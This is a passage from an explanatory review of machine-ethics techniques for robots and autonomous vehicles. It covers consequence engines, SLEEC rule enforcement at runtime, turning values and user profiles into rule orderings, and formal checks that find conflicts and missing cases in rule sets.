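Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the e-pucks used a weighted sum rather than the simple rule behind the table. The weights were chosen so that serious danger to a person would act as a veto. They rebuilt the engine with an explicit list of whose safety comes first and a table of how bad each outcome is, partly so that they could check it mathematically. Someone who had read only the simple rule could have predicted most of what the original robot did, but wouldn't have known which numbers to edit.

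Vanderelst and Winfield then moved the idea to Nao humanoid robots and gave them a version of Asimov's laws. The e-puck engine had evaluated every point on a grid, but the Nao version sampled only a few options, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes. The robot could walk to either of two marked places or to one of three points on the other robot's predicted path. About once a second, the layer scored these options and changed the robot's destination if the best score exceeded the worst by more than 0.2. The robot avoided a dangerous place when it had no orders, but walked towards it when ordered to. When the other robot was heading for danger, the first robot stopped carrying out its order, stepped in the way, and then resumed the order.

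This version has no score for obedience. When the person gives an order, the layer stops counting the robot's own safety. If the person is in no danger, all the options then score the same, so the layer leaves the ordered destination in place and the robot obeys. A reader looking for the Second Law in the code could easily miss this.

Bremner and colleagues' layer applies the ordering by comparing tasks first on danger to the person, then on the robot's objective, which may be a command, and then on danger to the robot. It moves to the next comparison only if the tasks tie. If every task the controller proposes leaves the person too close to danger, the layer generates alternatives, such as stepping into the person's path. In the e-puck experiments, the controller itself had to propose every possible action. Bremner and colleagues point out that modifying the controller to do this gives up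 the advantage of a layer that engineers can test independently.

### Imposing a corrective action

SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis and colleagues described in April 2026, checks whether the current situation matches a SLEEC rule and, if so, makes the robot carry out the response in that rule. It doesn't simulate or compare outcomes.

One of their rules covers patients with diabetes who ask for food between meals. The robot explains why they can't eat yet, unless their glucose is low, in which case it gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. The system would apply this rule in three steps:

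1. A monitor collects data from the robot's sensors, which in this scenario include readings from the patient's smartwatch. It turns the data into conditions, such as "it is mealtime" or "the patient has low glucose".
2. When a condition changes, a component called the enforcer asks the rule engine to run a model of all the rules. The model returns the obligations that apply, which here are to give the snack and inform the nurse.
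3. An executor translates the obligations into tasks that this particular robot can perform. The robot's own task manager then carries them out, and they override tasks it had already planned.

The rule model is an abstract state machine, a formal description of conditional steps that a computer can both analyse and run. A compiler produces it from the SLEEC rules, whereas the e-pucks depended on a separate hand-written version. The model also defines terms that the rules leave undefined, such as "too warm", which means a room temperature of 26°C or above. It can also list forbidden combinations of obligations, such as opening and closing the same door.

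This approach doesn't require predicting how people will move, but it covers only situations that somebody has written a rule for. SLEEC@run.time leaves any other situation to the robot's ordinary controller, whereas a consequence engine might find a useful response to a new danger by simulating it.

### How well and how fast it worked

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by assigning random values to the conditions in their nine rules. In every case, the system's obligations matched the ones the rules required.

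The conditions were simulated, so these tests don't show whether the robot would recognise that a patient was asleep, in pain or asking for food. They also can't show whether the rules are sensible, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, under the published rule for starting a training session, if a patient values privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open. The last exception reads "UNLESS permission was not asked IN WHICH CASE do nothing". Taken literally, this means the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked, so it never asks. The exception was probably meant to stop it from asking twice. If the rule model contains the same wording, a test that treats the rule as correct will count doing nothing as a success.

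For the tests, a small wheeled robot received the simulated conditions, and a workstation connected by Wi-Fi ran the ethics software. The obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, with a maximum delay of 104 milliseconds. The rule engine took only 1.68 milliseconds of that average, and passing messages and preparing data took most of the rest. Engineers would therefore speed up this system more by improving the connections between its parts than by shortening its nine rules.

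The engine takes longer with larger rule sets. De Sanctis and colleagues also generated 110 artificial sets with 10 to 60 rules each and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, counting the default response as a clause, and ran 50 cases on each. The engine's delay grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses made it about four times as long. The delay stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the sets, including one with 15 rules of 20 clauses each. The largest published set they compared has 39 rules for a car, and the engine took about 15 milliseconds for a set of about that size.

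Distance gives a better idea of what these delays mean:

| Delay | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 76.1 milliseconds (average in the tests) | about 8 cm | about 1 m |
| 104 milliseconds (longest in the tests) | about 10 cm | about 1.4 m |
| 0.5 seconds (between runs of the e-puck engine) | 50 cm | about 7 m |

An indoor robot that moves 8 centimetres before it receives an instruction will usually cause no trouble, unless it is very close to someone. For a car, travelling an extra metre could mean hitting a pedestrian, and the car also needs time to detect the pedestrian and brake. A full set of traffic rules could also take longer to process. If each of the roughly 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimate became a SLEEC rule with one exception, the set would have 400 clauses, and the growth in these tests suggests a delay of very roughly half a second. Cars would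 probably still need a simpler, faster system for emergency braking.

De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated their exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions required it, asked the user how to proceed. The prototype did not yet handle delays or deadlines, so it could not enforce the rule's one-minute rest. Another of their rules, which gives the robot five minutes to wake a patient gently for a meal before it alerts a nurse, would also need this feature.

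### Changing the rules during operation

To change the rules in SLEEC@run.time, experts edit the text, the compiler turns it into a new rule model, and the developers check the model. A configuration component then uploads it to the rule engine's server while the robot is running. The enforcer needs no changes because it keeps sending requests to the same server. In the published experiments, however, the researchers loaded each rule model before its test cases began and did not report changing the rules partway through a task.

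Some changes require new capabilities as well as an upload. If the centre adds a rule about patients who are crying, the monitor needs a way to detect crying. If the rule requires the robot to fetch a blanket, the executor must translate that obligation into tasks the robot can do. A change that only reorders existing conditions and responses is much easier to make while the robot is running.

Uploading a new model may not affect what the robot is already doing. In the system's design, a change in conditions triggers the enforcer. Suppose the robot is streaming video to a nurse when the centre uploads a rule that forbids it. If the patient and the room stay the same, no condition changes, and the video could continue under the old rule. The upload itself should therefore trigger a check of the current situation.

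A robot can safely stop the video at any moment, but it may not be safe to stop partway through a movement. A robot that is helping someone out of bed should not let go because a new rule requires it to ask permission first. De Sanctis and colleagues say that a robot should change its behaviour only in a quiescent state, meaning a stable one in which the change is safe. The robot would finish lowering the person back onto the bed, or help them to stand securely, and then apply the new rule. The same requirement applies to ordinary corrective actions. The 76.1-millisecond average covers the time until the robot receives an obligation, and reaching a safe point to act on it could take several seconds more.

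*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how the consequence engine on the humanoid robots could create a new goal while the robot was still pursuing an earlier one, if the world had changed. The newer goal then took priority. A rule change could also have this effect, and a robot that kept switching between half-finished tasks might complete none of them, like the e-puck that tried to save two others.

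A rule change can also disrupt a deadline that is already running. Suppose the robot has spent four of its five minutes trying to wake a patient when the centre uploads a new mealtime rule. The nurse may never get the alert if the system discards the old obligation, and if it restarts the five minutes, the alert could come four minutes late for someone whose glucose is falling. A safer procedure would keep the original deadline until the new rules explicitly replace or cancel it. The system would also need to record which version of the rules set each deadline, so that staff can tell why an alert came after its rule had changed.

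## How are a user's or an institution's values turned into settings?

A value such as "respect autonomy" doesn't tell a robot what to do. To turn it into a rule, designers pick a proxy, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the value. For example, a robot can't detect respect, but it can check whether a patient said yes. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses two proxies for autonomy: getting the user's consent and following the user's instructions. These can conflict. If a man tells a dressing robot to stop asking questions and get on with it, the robot can't follow that instruction and also keep asking for his consent.

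### From a value to a rule

Townsend and colleagues worked out a method for writing SLEEC rules, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The designers go through five stages with users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and others:

1. They choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and add principles such as autonomy and privacy from law, professional codes and local custom. They deliberately leave the list unranked.
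2. They choose proxies and match them to what the robot can do, which gives simple first rules. For example, when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
3. They look for ways in which each rule could damage another value. Open curtains could expose someone who is undressed.
4. They decide which value matters more in that situation and write an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.
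5. They record how the exception affects each value, then check the new rule for new problems. A refusal could badly upset the user, so they add a second exception: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains.

This is the curtain rule that Assadi and Inverardi rewrote as a chain. It contains a priority ordering in which severe distress outranks privacy, and privacy outranks an ordinary request. The ordering holds only for curtains, because Townsend and colleagues think that the importance of a principle depends on the context. Oddly, the rule lets a distraught user get the curtains opened but not a calm user who doesn't mind being seen. Another round of the process might catch this. Townsend and colleagues don't expect any list of exceptions to be complete, and suggest stopping when further work would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule.

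A badly chosen proxy can be dangerous. Calinescu and colleagues use assent as a proxy for autonomy, and their original rule for falls barred the robot from making an emergency call for four minutes unless the person assented. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would have treated their silence as a refusal. The revised rule applies the ban only to people who are responsive and shortens it to one minute. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

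The revised rule would still work poorly for the woman on the bathroom floor, who is awake but not making sense. A robot that checks only for a response would count a confused "no" as a refusal. After the minute is up, the rule permits a call but no longer requires one.

Writing rules like this is slow. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a language model drafts them. An expert describes the robot's task and names the relevant principles, the model proposes rules, and the expert reviews and ranks them. The expert can therefore rank only rules that the model proposed or that the expert noticed were missing.

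### What four experts changed

De Sanctis and colleagues followed Townsend's method to write the nine rules that their enforcement software applies in the rehabilitation centre. Two of the researchers then interviewed four experts separately. They asked whether each rule was correct, effective, linked to the right principles and in the right SLEEC categories, and ended by asking what was missing. The team revised the rules in response.

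The experts mostly approved of the rules, but they changed the content as well as the wording. One proposed a new rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of being tired, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. Another suggested splitting the rule for starting a training session into separate rules for patients who agree to leave the door open in a warm room and patients who don't. The final version still contains the faulty exception about asking for permission.

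The experts disagreed about the exception in the rule on personal data, which stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. De Sanctis and colleagues had linked the exception to autonomy, and two experts agreed that it preserves autonomy. A third argued that it reflects a legal requirement and doesn't promote autonomy. The researchers accepted the third expert's argument, and their published table lists the exception under privacy and explainability.

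The robot behaves the same way on either reading, but the reading affects who could change the clause. If the clause expresses the patient's autonomy, she could relax it herself, for example by agreeing in advance that any nurse may see her data after a fall. If it is a legal duty, the centre would need to ask a lawyer first, whatever she prefers. Both readings can be true, since a law can require consent to protect autonomy. The table would have been more useful if it had listed both, because someone who searches it for rules that affect autonomy will now miss a clause about consent.

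All four experts were computing academics who had published on SLEEC rules. They were well placed to spot a badly formed exception, but a patient might have had more to say about a robot encouraging them when they are tired. Earlier in the project, however, Calinescu and colleagues chose their two use cases with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

### Choosing a ready-made ordering

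Few car passengers would spend months on their rules, as a rehabilitation centre can. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes that the user pick one of six ethical theories on the car's screen. The car stores the choice and uses it only when it can't avoid a collision. Each theory ranks the same eight concerns, always with animals and objects last. The top three concerns under each theory are as follows.

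| Setting | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Harm the fewest people | Least severe harm to any person | Passengers and people outside, equally |
| Distributive justice | Least severe harm to any person | Harm the fewest people | Passengers and people outside, equally |
| Deontology | People outside, equally with children or incapacitated people inside | Harm the fewest people | Least severe harm to any person |
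| Kantian | People outside | Harm the fewest people | Passengers |
| Altruism | People outside | Passengers | Harm the fewest people |
| Ethical egoism | Passengers | People outside | Harm the fewest people |

Suppose the car must hit either one pedestrian, who will die, or two pedestrians, who will each break a leg. The utilitarian setting minimizes the number of people harmed, so the car kills the one. The distributive justice setting minimizes the worst injury to any individual, so the car hits the two. Many utilitarians would strongly object to the first result, because they care about how badly people suffer as well as how many do. A passenger who thinks of herself as a utilitarian could therefore choose the utilitarian setting and get the opposite of what she wants.

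If a car must harm either one passenger or one pedestrian, and the harm would be equal, the egoist setting protects the passenger and the altruist setting protects the pedestrian. The utilitarian setting does not decide between them. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues allow the egoist setting only when equal numbers of people are inside and outside the car, because they reject valuing one life above two or more.

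The researchers also leave unclear how the car would use the orderings. They rank the concerns, but write that the car would choose the manoeuvre that complies with the greatest number of constraints. If the car only counted how many concerns each manoeuvre satisfied, it would behave the same way under all six settings. The examples above assume a lexicographic ordering. The researchers had not yet simulated the system, and doing so might have exposed the problem.

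### Learning an ordering from judged cases

People may find it easier to judge a particular case than to choose between theories. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson describe software that derives a general principle from such judgements. Ethicists enter dilemmas and state which action is preferable. The software then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. The rule must favour the preferred action in every case and never the rejected one.

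Suppose ethicists are considering whether a care robot should tell a nurse that a patient has refused a medicine, and they score the harm at stake from 0 to 3. They say the robot should respect the refusal of a vitamin (0) or a mild painkiller (1), but alert the nurse if the patient refuses insulin (3). From these cases, the software could learn to alert the nurse if the harm is at least 2, or only if it is 3. Both rules fit all three cases, but only the first would alert the nurse about a refused blood-pressure tablet that scores 2, which the ethicists never discussed.

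A system can learn an ethical principle from a few cases. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested an earlier system, MedEthEx, on a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. It needed only four training cases and decided the other 14 by generalising. The journal version of *GenEth* tests principles learned in this way with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the system's answers with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the system captures what ethicists think, though patients might think differently.

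The learned principle is readable, unlike the pedestrian detector's neural network. *GENETH*, an earlier paper by Anderson and Anderson, points out that readers can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. A nurse who thinks an alert was wrong could look up the judgement behind it. But the method begins with cases on which there is general agreement, according to the Andersons' website, Machine Ethics. It therefore has the fewest cases to learn from where experts disagree, as they did about the consent clause.

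*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) offers a more flexible ordering for learning agents. The agent holds default rules, some of which can rank other rules. For example, one might state that safety outranks privacy in an emergency. One rule outranks another if this follows from the facts and the conclusions the agent has already accepted. The ordering can change with the situation without anyone editing it, so a reader has to follow the agent's reasoning to find out which order applied. Designers still have to choose some numbers with ethical consequences, but a threshold that is part of the explicit reasoning is at least visible.

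### Building a personal profile

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) lets users grade their own priorities. A user's ethical profile lists dispositions, such as "give precedence to injured people", with a grade for each one in each context. In the paper's example, a traveller called Alice grades this disposition 3 at the airport and 4 in hospital. She enters the grades in a phone app and can reuse them with any compatible robot. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) applies the same sort of profile to service robots that are interrupted during a task.

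Memon and colleagues define the profile as a partial order, but their software adds up the grades, so the profile works as a weighted score. At the airport, Alice gives 2 to elderly people, 2 to people travelling with a pet, and a higher grade to injured people. An elderly man with a dog scores 4, so he goes ahead of someone whose only condition is an injury. Alice may not have expected this when she set the grades.

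Researchers have built profiles from product reviews and social media activity as well as from questionnaires and surveys, so a profile can contain priorities that its owner never knowingly stated.

### When two robots serve people with different settings

Memon and colleagues use these profiles when two robots need the same thing at once. In their main example, one robot is guiding Alice through the airport in a wheelchair, and another is guiding Bob, an elderly man who is late for his flight. They reach a lift that has room for only one of them. Each robot knows its own user's grades and conditions, and judges the other's offers by

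score = grades for the conditions disclosed by the other robot − grades for its own user's conditions

Both sets of grades come from the profile of the user whose robot is judging the offer. The robot gives way only if the score is above zero. The negotiation then runs like this:

1. Bob's robot asks to go first and discloses that he is elderly.
2. Alice's profile gives elderly people 2, and her own injury and flight anxiety add up to 4. The score is −2, so her robot refuses.
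3. Alice's robot asks to go first and discloses her injury. Bob's robot applies his grades and refuses.
4. Bob's robot repeats its request and adds that his flight is about to board. Alice gives 5 to people in an emergency, so the score is now 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. Her robot accepts, and Bob takes the lift.

If a robot runs out of conditions to disclose, it keeps listening to the other robot's offers. Once both have run out, they stop and fall back on a fixed rule, such as first come, first served.

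The researchers tested the system on two small wheeled robots. They invented ten users with different profiles, paired them in all 45 possible ways, and ran each pair four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario. The robots agreed in 140 of 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of 180 hospital runs (73.3%). Sixteen pairs had different outcomes in the two scenarios. Negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most, which is too short to matter much to people waiting for a lift.

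Every result, including the failures to agree, matched what the researchers had worked out by hand. This shows that the software applies the profiles correctly. Since the researchers wrote the profiles themselves, the results can't show whether real travellers would accept the outcomes.

In further tests with randomly generated users, larger profiles barely slowed the robots, but extra conditions slowed them more because each one adds an offer. With 100 conditions that were all true, negotiation between the robots took 11.5 seconds on average, though none of the ten invented users had more than eight conditions.

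Privacy is a bigger problem than delay. The robots disclose one condition at a time to reveal no more than necessary, but when they fail to agree, both have revealed every condition they had to offer. In the airport tests, a version of Alice who was injured, pregnant and stressed by crowds failed to agree with Bob. Her robot would have disclosed all of this to a stranger's robot, and a fixed rule would still have decided who went first. However, the robots are designed to delete passengers' information after the mission.

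The scoring also favours selfish users. Someone who gives zero to everyone else's conditions never has to give way, and still goes first whenever the other user is generous. If two users are both considerate, but Alice ranks age above injury and Bob ranks injury above age, each robot would accept the other's first offer, so whichever asks first wins. For the ten invented users, the results were the same whichever robot started.

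### Are stated preferences good enough for emergencies?

Memon and colleagues leave emergencies to the robot's built-in behaviour, which can overrule a negotiation at any stage. This is sensible because a grade someone chose while thinking about queues is poor evidence of what she would want if a life were at stake. The invented users' grades differed enough even between an airport and a hospital to change the outcome for about a third of the pairs.

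Preferences can also change over time. Calinescu and colleagues describe consent as a continuing process that needs renewal over days or weeks, while a robot decides in fractions of a second. The woman with the care robot refused video on the day it arrived. By the night of her fall, she might have come to trust the nurses, or a bad experience might have made her refusal firmer.

People have little chance to learn from choosing a setting that applies only in rare events. Someone who sets a heating system too low will feel cold that evening and turn it up, but most passengers would never see their car's collision setting in use. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues argue that choosing a setting isn't premeditated harm, because neither the user nor the programmer knows the circumstances of a future accident. This lack of knowledge is a reasonable defence against blame, but it also casts doubt on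 whether the choice was well informed.

Still, a manufacturer's default is based on no better knowledge of what this woman wants, and she can't explain her wishes while she is confused on the floor. She was clear-headed when she refused earlier, but how much weight that refusal deserves depends on what she had in mind. If she was picturing strangers watching her eat breakfast, it is weak evidence of what she would want after a fall.

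Designers could therefore ask about the emergency itself, and ask again every few months and after any incident. They could ask her whether, if she has fallen and can't answer sensibly, the nurse on duty may see one picture. If she agrees, they can add a hedge clause for that case. If she still refuses, her refusal is a much stronger reason to keep the robot's camera closed than her general objection to video was.

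## Can a new ordering be checked before the robot uses it?

Software can search a rule set for several kinds of fault before the robot loads it. Suppose the woman agrees to the picture, and someone adds the hedge clause to the robot's rules. The clause may be sensible on its own but clash with a rule that somebody else wrote a year earlier. Without a check, nobody might find out until she falls.

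### Faults that a change can introduce

Two rules can demand incompatible actions. The original rules for Calinescu and colleagues' home-care robot included these two, reworded here:

```
when the smoke alarm sounds then call for help within 2 minutes

when a person is on the floor then call for help within 4 minutes
  unless they do not assent
  in which case do not call for help for 4 minutes
```

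If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call until the fourth. This is called a situational conflict because the rules clash only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of such a fall. The revised rule removes the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute, so that it ends before the two-minute deadline for calling. But the robot still can't report a fire during that minute. An exception for the smoke alarm would remove both the conflict and this delay.

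A new clause can also be one that never fires. Suppose an editor wants the robot to check with dressed users before it opens the curtains after dark, and adds the last line here:

```
when the user asks for open curtains then open them
  unless the user is undressed in which case leave them closed
  unless the user is dressed and it is dark in which case ask first
```

Each "unless" is an exception to the one before it, so the last clause applies only to someone who is both undressed and dressed, which means the robot will never ask.

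Other rules can apply, but the robot can't obey them when they do. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes if a dressed user asks, and a second forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. Every request from a dressed user forces the robot to break a rule.

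A missing case is harder to notice, because every rule in the set may look fine. Another version of the curtain rule has an exception without a response:

```
when the user asks for open curtains then open them within 30 minutes
  unless the user is undressed
```

If the user is undressed, the robot doesn't have to open the curtains, but no rule forbids it from opening them and exposing the user to the street.

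Finally, an exception can defeat the purpose of its rule, as the fall rule's exception does for unconscious people. Rules without exceptions can also together defeat a purpose. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, even if the designers wanted it to stay for half an hour.

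### How a checker finds them

A careful reader can find these faults in a list of three rules, but it is much harder in a list of 30 with exceptions and deadlines. Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a situation satisfying a set of conditions. A situation here is a timeline of events and the robot's data at each moment. The solver either returns an example or proves that none exists, a process called satisfiability checking. Depending on the fault being checked, an example can show that the fault is present or that it is absent.

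| Possible fault | Conditions given to the solver | Fault if the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can never obey a rule | The robot obeys every rule, and this rule applies | No situation |
| The rules block their own purpose | The robot obeys every rule, and does what its designers want | No situation |
| A case is missing | The robot obeys every rule, and a named harm occurs | A situation |
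| Rules conflict in some situations | The robot has broken no rule yet, but other rules block a response it now owes | A situation |
| A rule is redundant | The robot obeys all the other rules but breaks this one | No situation |

The first curtain rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of the request, and the second requires it to wait more than 40. No opening time satisfies both, so the robot can never obey the first rule. For the missing case, the solver returns a short example in which an undressed user asks for open curtains and the robot opens them, so an editor can see the problem without knowing any logic.

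Redundant rules do no harm at first, but they can interfere with later edits. In Feng and colleagues' example, the robot must signal when a dressed user asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. These two rules make a separate 30-minute deadline unnecessary. If someone later extends the 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute rule still applies, and the edit has only half its intended effect. Finding this redundancy requires considering all three rules together. Another tool, which Calinescu and colleagues describe, would miss it because it compares rules in pairs.

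LEGOS-SLEEC can also miss conflicts, because it looks for situations in which other rules already block a required response, and some conflicts develop without such a situation. For repairs, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends starting with rules that the robot can never obey, because they also produce conflicts in particular situations, and leaving redundancies until last.

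### What the checkers have found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including a dressing robot, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that directs patients in an emergency department. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist wrote the rules with a safety analyst and engineers. Checking each set of rules took less than a minute on a laptop.

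| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Missing case | 38 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Purpose blocked by the rules | 2 |
| Rule that the robot can never obey | 0 |

The writers had already reviewed their rules by hand, which probably explains the zero. Each conflict they missed depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures the robot could look up, so a person reading the list would have had to think of that exact combination to find it.

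All nine rule sets had missing cases. However, the tool can test only for harms that someone has named, and naming them takes judgement. For example, the writers discussed at length whether it would be bad if patients could disconnect the sensors that track their health. They dismissed six other reported cases because they had described the harm too broadly. All the writers were co-authors of the paper, but they worked separately from the tool's developers.

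Later work has tried to make the reports easier to understand. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) removed more than 80% of the measures from the conflict reports as irrelevant. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved conflicts faster with the new version, though its autocomplete accounted for some of the time saved. For missing cases, it lists existing rules that might need editing. This helped when it listed three rules, but less when it listed nine.

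Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain each conflict and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes for each task. With the language model, both groups fixed all four faulty rules, and one group did so in half the time. Without it, both groups fixed two faulty rules in a different rule set. These results are encouraging, but two groups are too few to show how much the model helps.

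A suggested repair can also hide an ethical choice. In Kleijwegt and colleagues' example, one rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call if the emergency is minor. Deleting either rule ends the conflict, and a checker would accept either repair, but only deleting the second rule gets help for someone with a minor injury.

De Sanctis and colleagues check their rule model for rules that never fire and for rules that give the same obligation two different values at once. These checks would probably miss the fault in their rule for starting a training session, under which the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked. If the model treats "permission was asked" as outside information, the clause can fire in at least one of the situations that are checked, even though nothing would ever make the condition true on the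 real robot.

Even a rule set without faults doesn't help if the robot's design breaks it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes what it is doing before it responds to an emergency. Their tool checked a model of this design against the fall rule and produced a timeline in which the robot breaks the rule. The robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls, abandons the task three minutes later, and calls for help two minutes after that. The call comes five minutes after the fall, but the rule allows only four, so the engineers have to change the design.

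### Checking the ethics layer

Model checking is a kind of formal verification in which software explores every possible run of a program or model and checks whether a property holds in each. Dennis and colleagues used it on their version of the consequence engine, which chooses the action with the best predicted outcome for people and then for the robot. They separated the engine from any particular robot or arena and gave it four unnamed actions. Each action could carry any combination of four labels: person in hole, robot in hole, person in collision and robot in collision. The model checker tried all 16 combinations for each action with all those for the other three, or 16⁴ = 65,536 cases.

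They proved that the engine selects an action labelled "person in hole" only if all the other actions have that label too. It selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative either does the same or harms a person. The engine therefore applies the ordering its designers intended.

Dennis and colleagues got less reassuring results when they put the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk into it. They proved that a person never fell in if the robot detected the danger and had a safe path to them, but they couldn't prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. The second person fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, close to its goal, which often left it on the wrong side of the hole. The engine compares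 only the immediate results of each move, so the robot can follow the ordering perfectly and still end up where it can't help anyone.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a similar check on a governor, a layer that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. For each law and each pair of tasks, either task could be better or they could tie. Three tasks make three pairs, so three laws require nine comparisons, with up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of results. They found that the governor chose a task that violated the Third Law only when every other task violated the First or Second.

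This result concerns the software, and Dennis and Fisher point out that it doesn't show whether Asimov's laws match the values of the people affected. Many dilemmas have no agreed answer to check the rules against, so Dennis and Fisher suggest testing the rules on particular scenarios where people agree on what should happen. In one such test, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing. For every combination of four possible landing sites, the model checker tested whether the aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available.

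Dennis and Fisher argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to read the rules and approve them. They base this on a smart home they helped to develop. Its designers gave the lights being on a score of −1, since lights use electricity, and people being safe a score of +10. They also gave it the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. In a fire at night, people can't find their way out unless the lights are on. Because the lights had a negative score and were a means to safety, the principle prevented the house from evacuating anyone.

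Most people who read the two scores would probably have approved them. A scenario test that checks whether the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night, exposes the problem immediately. The designers couldn't agree on a repair at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the use of electricity as another consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad effect is no longer one of the steps that lead to safety. That would correct the world model without changing the ethical principle.

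### When the robot misjudges the situation

Drechsler and Plump compare ethical verification with the verification of computer chips, where a proof covers the design as modelled but does not catch errors in the model itself. In their framework, the program receives labels such as "violates autonomy" and cannot check whether they are correct.

For the curtain rule that Assadi and Inverardi rewrote, with its exceptions for undressed and highly distressed users, a model checker has only four combinations to try:

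| Undressed | Highly distressed | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open |
| No | Yes | Open |
| Yes | No | Keep closed |
| Yes | Yes | Open |

Suppose the robot passes this check. A man who panics in closed rooms has just had a bath and asks it to open the curtains. The robot's software recognises distress by a raised voice and fast speech, but this man goes quiet when he panics. The robot records him as undressed and calm, keeps the curtains closed, and explains why. It has correctly applied the third row of the table to what it recorded, but the man is distressed, so the fourth row should have applied.

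The proof is still valid, because it covers only the labels. Moving distress higher in the ordering wouldn't help him either, because the robot has recorded no distress to rank. If the software recognised 80% of highly distressed people, a robot with a valid proof would still leave the curtains closed on one in five of those who were undressed. More sensitive software would help some of them, but the robot would also expose more people who are undressed and calm.

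The designers need to test separately how well the robot recognizes distress, on people who express it in different ways. They could also make the rule depend less on recognizing distress. The robot could tell the man that he is undressed and ask whether he still wants the curtains open. A yes would be better evidence of what he wants than the sound of his voice.

### What to check again after one setting changes

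*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a patient with wearable health sensors who switches from full to partial tracking during outdoor monitoring. LEGOS-SLEEC found that the new setting forbids the tracking, while another rule requires it to be under way within 300 seconds of its start. The system's engineer objected that switching off the sensors would undermine the system. The engineer and two software requirements experts agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the restriction on outdoor tracking. This ended the conflict, but a patient who asked for less tracking would still be tracked outdoors. No patients took part in the discussion, and they might have preferred a different solution.

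A change to one setting can therefore affect rules that the user never looked at. How much needs rechecking depends on the kind of change:

- After any change to a rule, the checker should run on the whole set, along with the list of purposes and named harms. Faults can involve three rules at once, and a full run takes less than a minute for sets of up to 39 rules.
- After a change of ordering, engineers must repeat any proof that assumed the old one. Dennis and colleagues proved their results for an engine that puts people first, and the results would be false if someone moved the robot to the top. A proof that the engine follows whatever list it receives would still hold.
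- After a change to a detector's threshold, such as the level at which distress counts as high, the logical proofs still hold, but the designers need to test the detector again.

Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot that learns its user's values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise a warning if the user's preferences seem to contradict widely shared ethics. This is only a proposal so far. According to Calinescu and colleagues, changing the rules during operation without losing the original guarantees is still an unsolved problem.

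A manufacturer might prefer to check every possible ordering before sale. Five freely ordered rules have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orderings, or 541 if rules can share a level. Ten rules have 3,628,800 even without ties. If each check takes half a minute, checking 120 orderings takes an hour, and checking all the orderings of ten rules without ties takes about three and a half years. The manufacturer could instead check only the ordering that a user picks, but the user might then find that the robot rejects it.

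Limits on what users can change make the number much smaller. For five rules:

| Permitted changes | Orderings to check |
|---|---|
| Any order, without ties | 120 |
| Protection of life stays first | 24 |
| Life and serious harm stay first and second | 6 |
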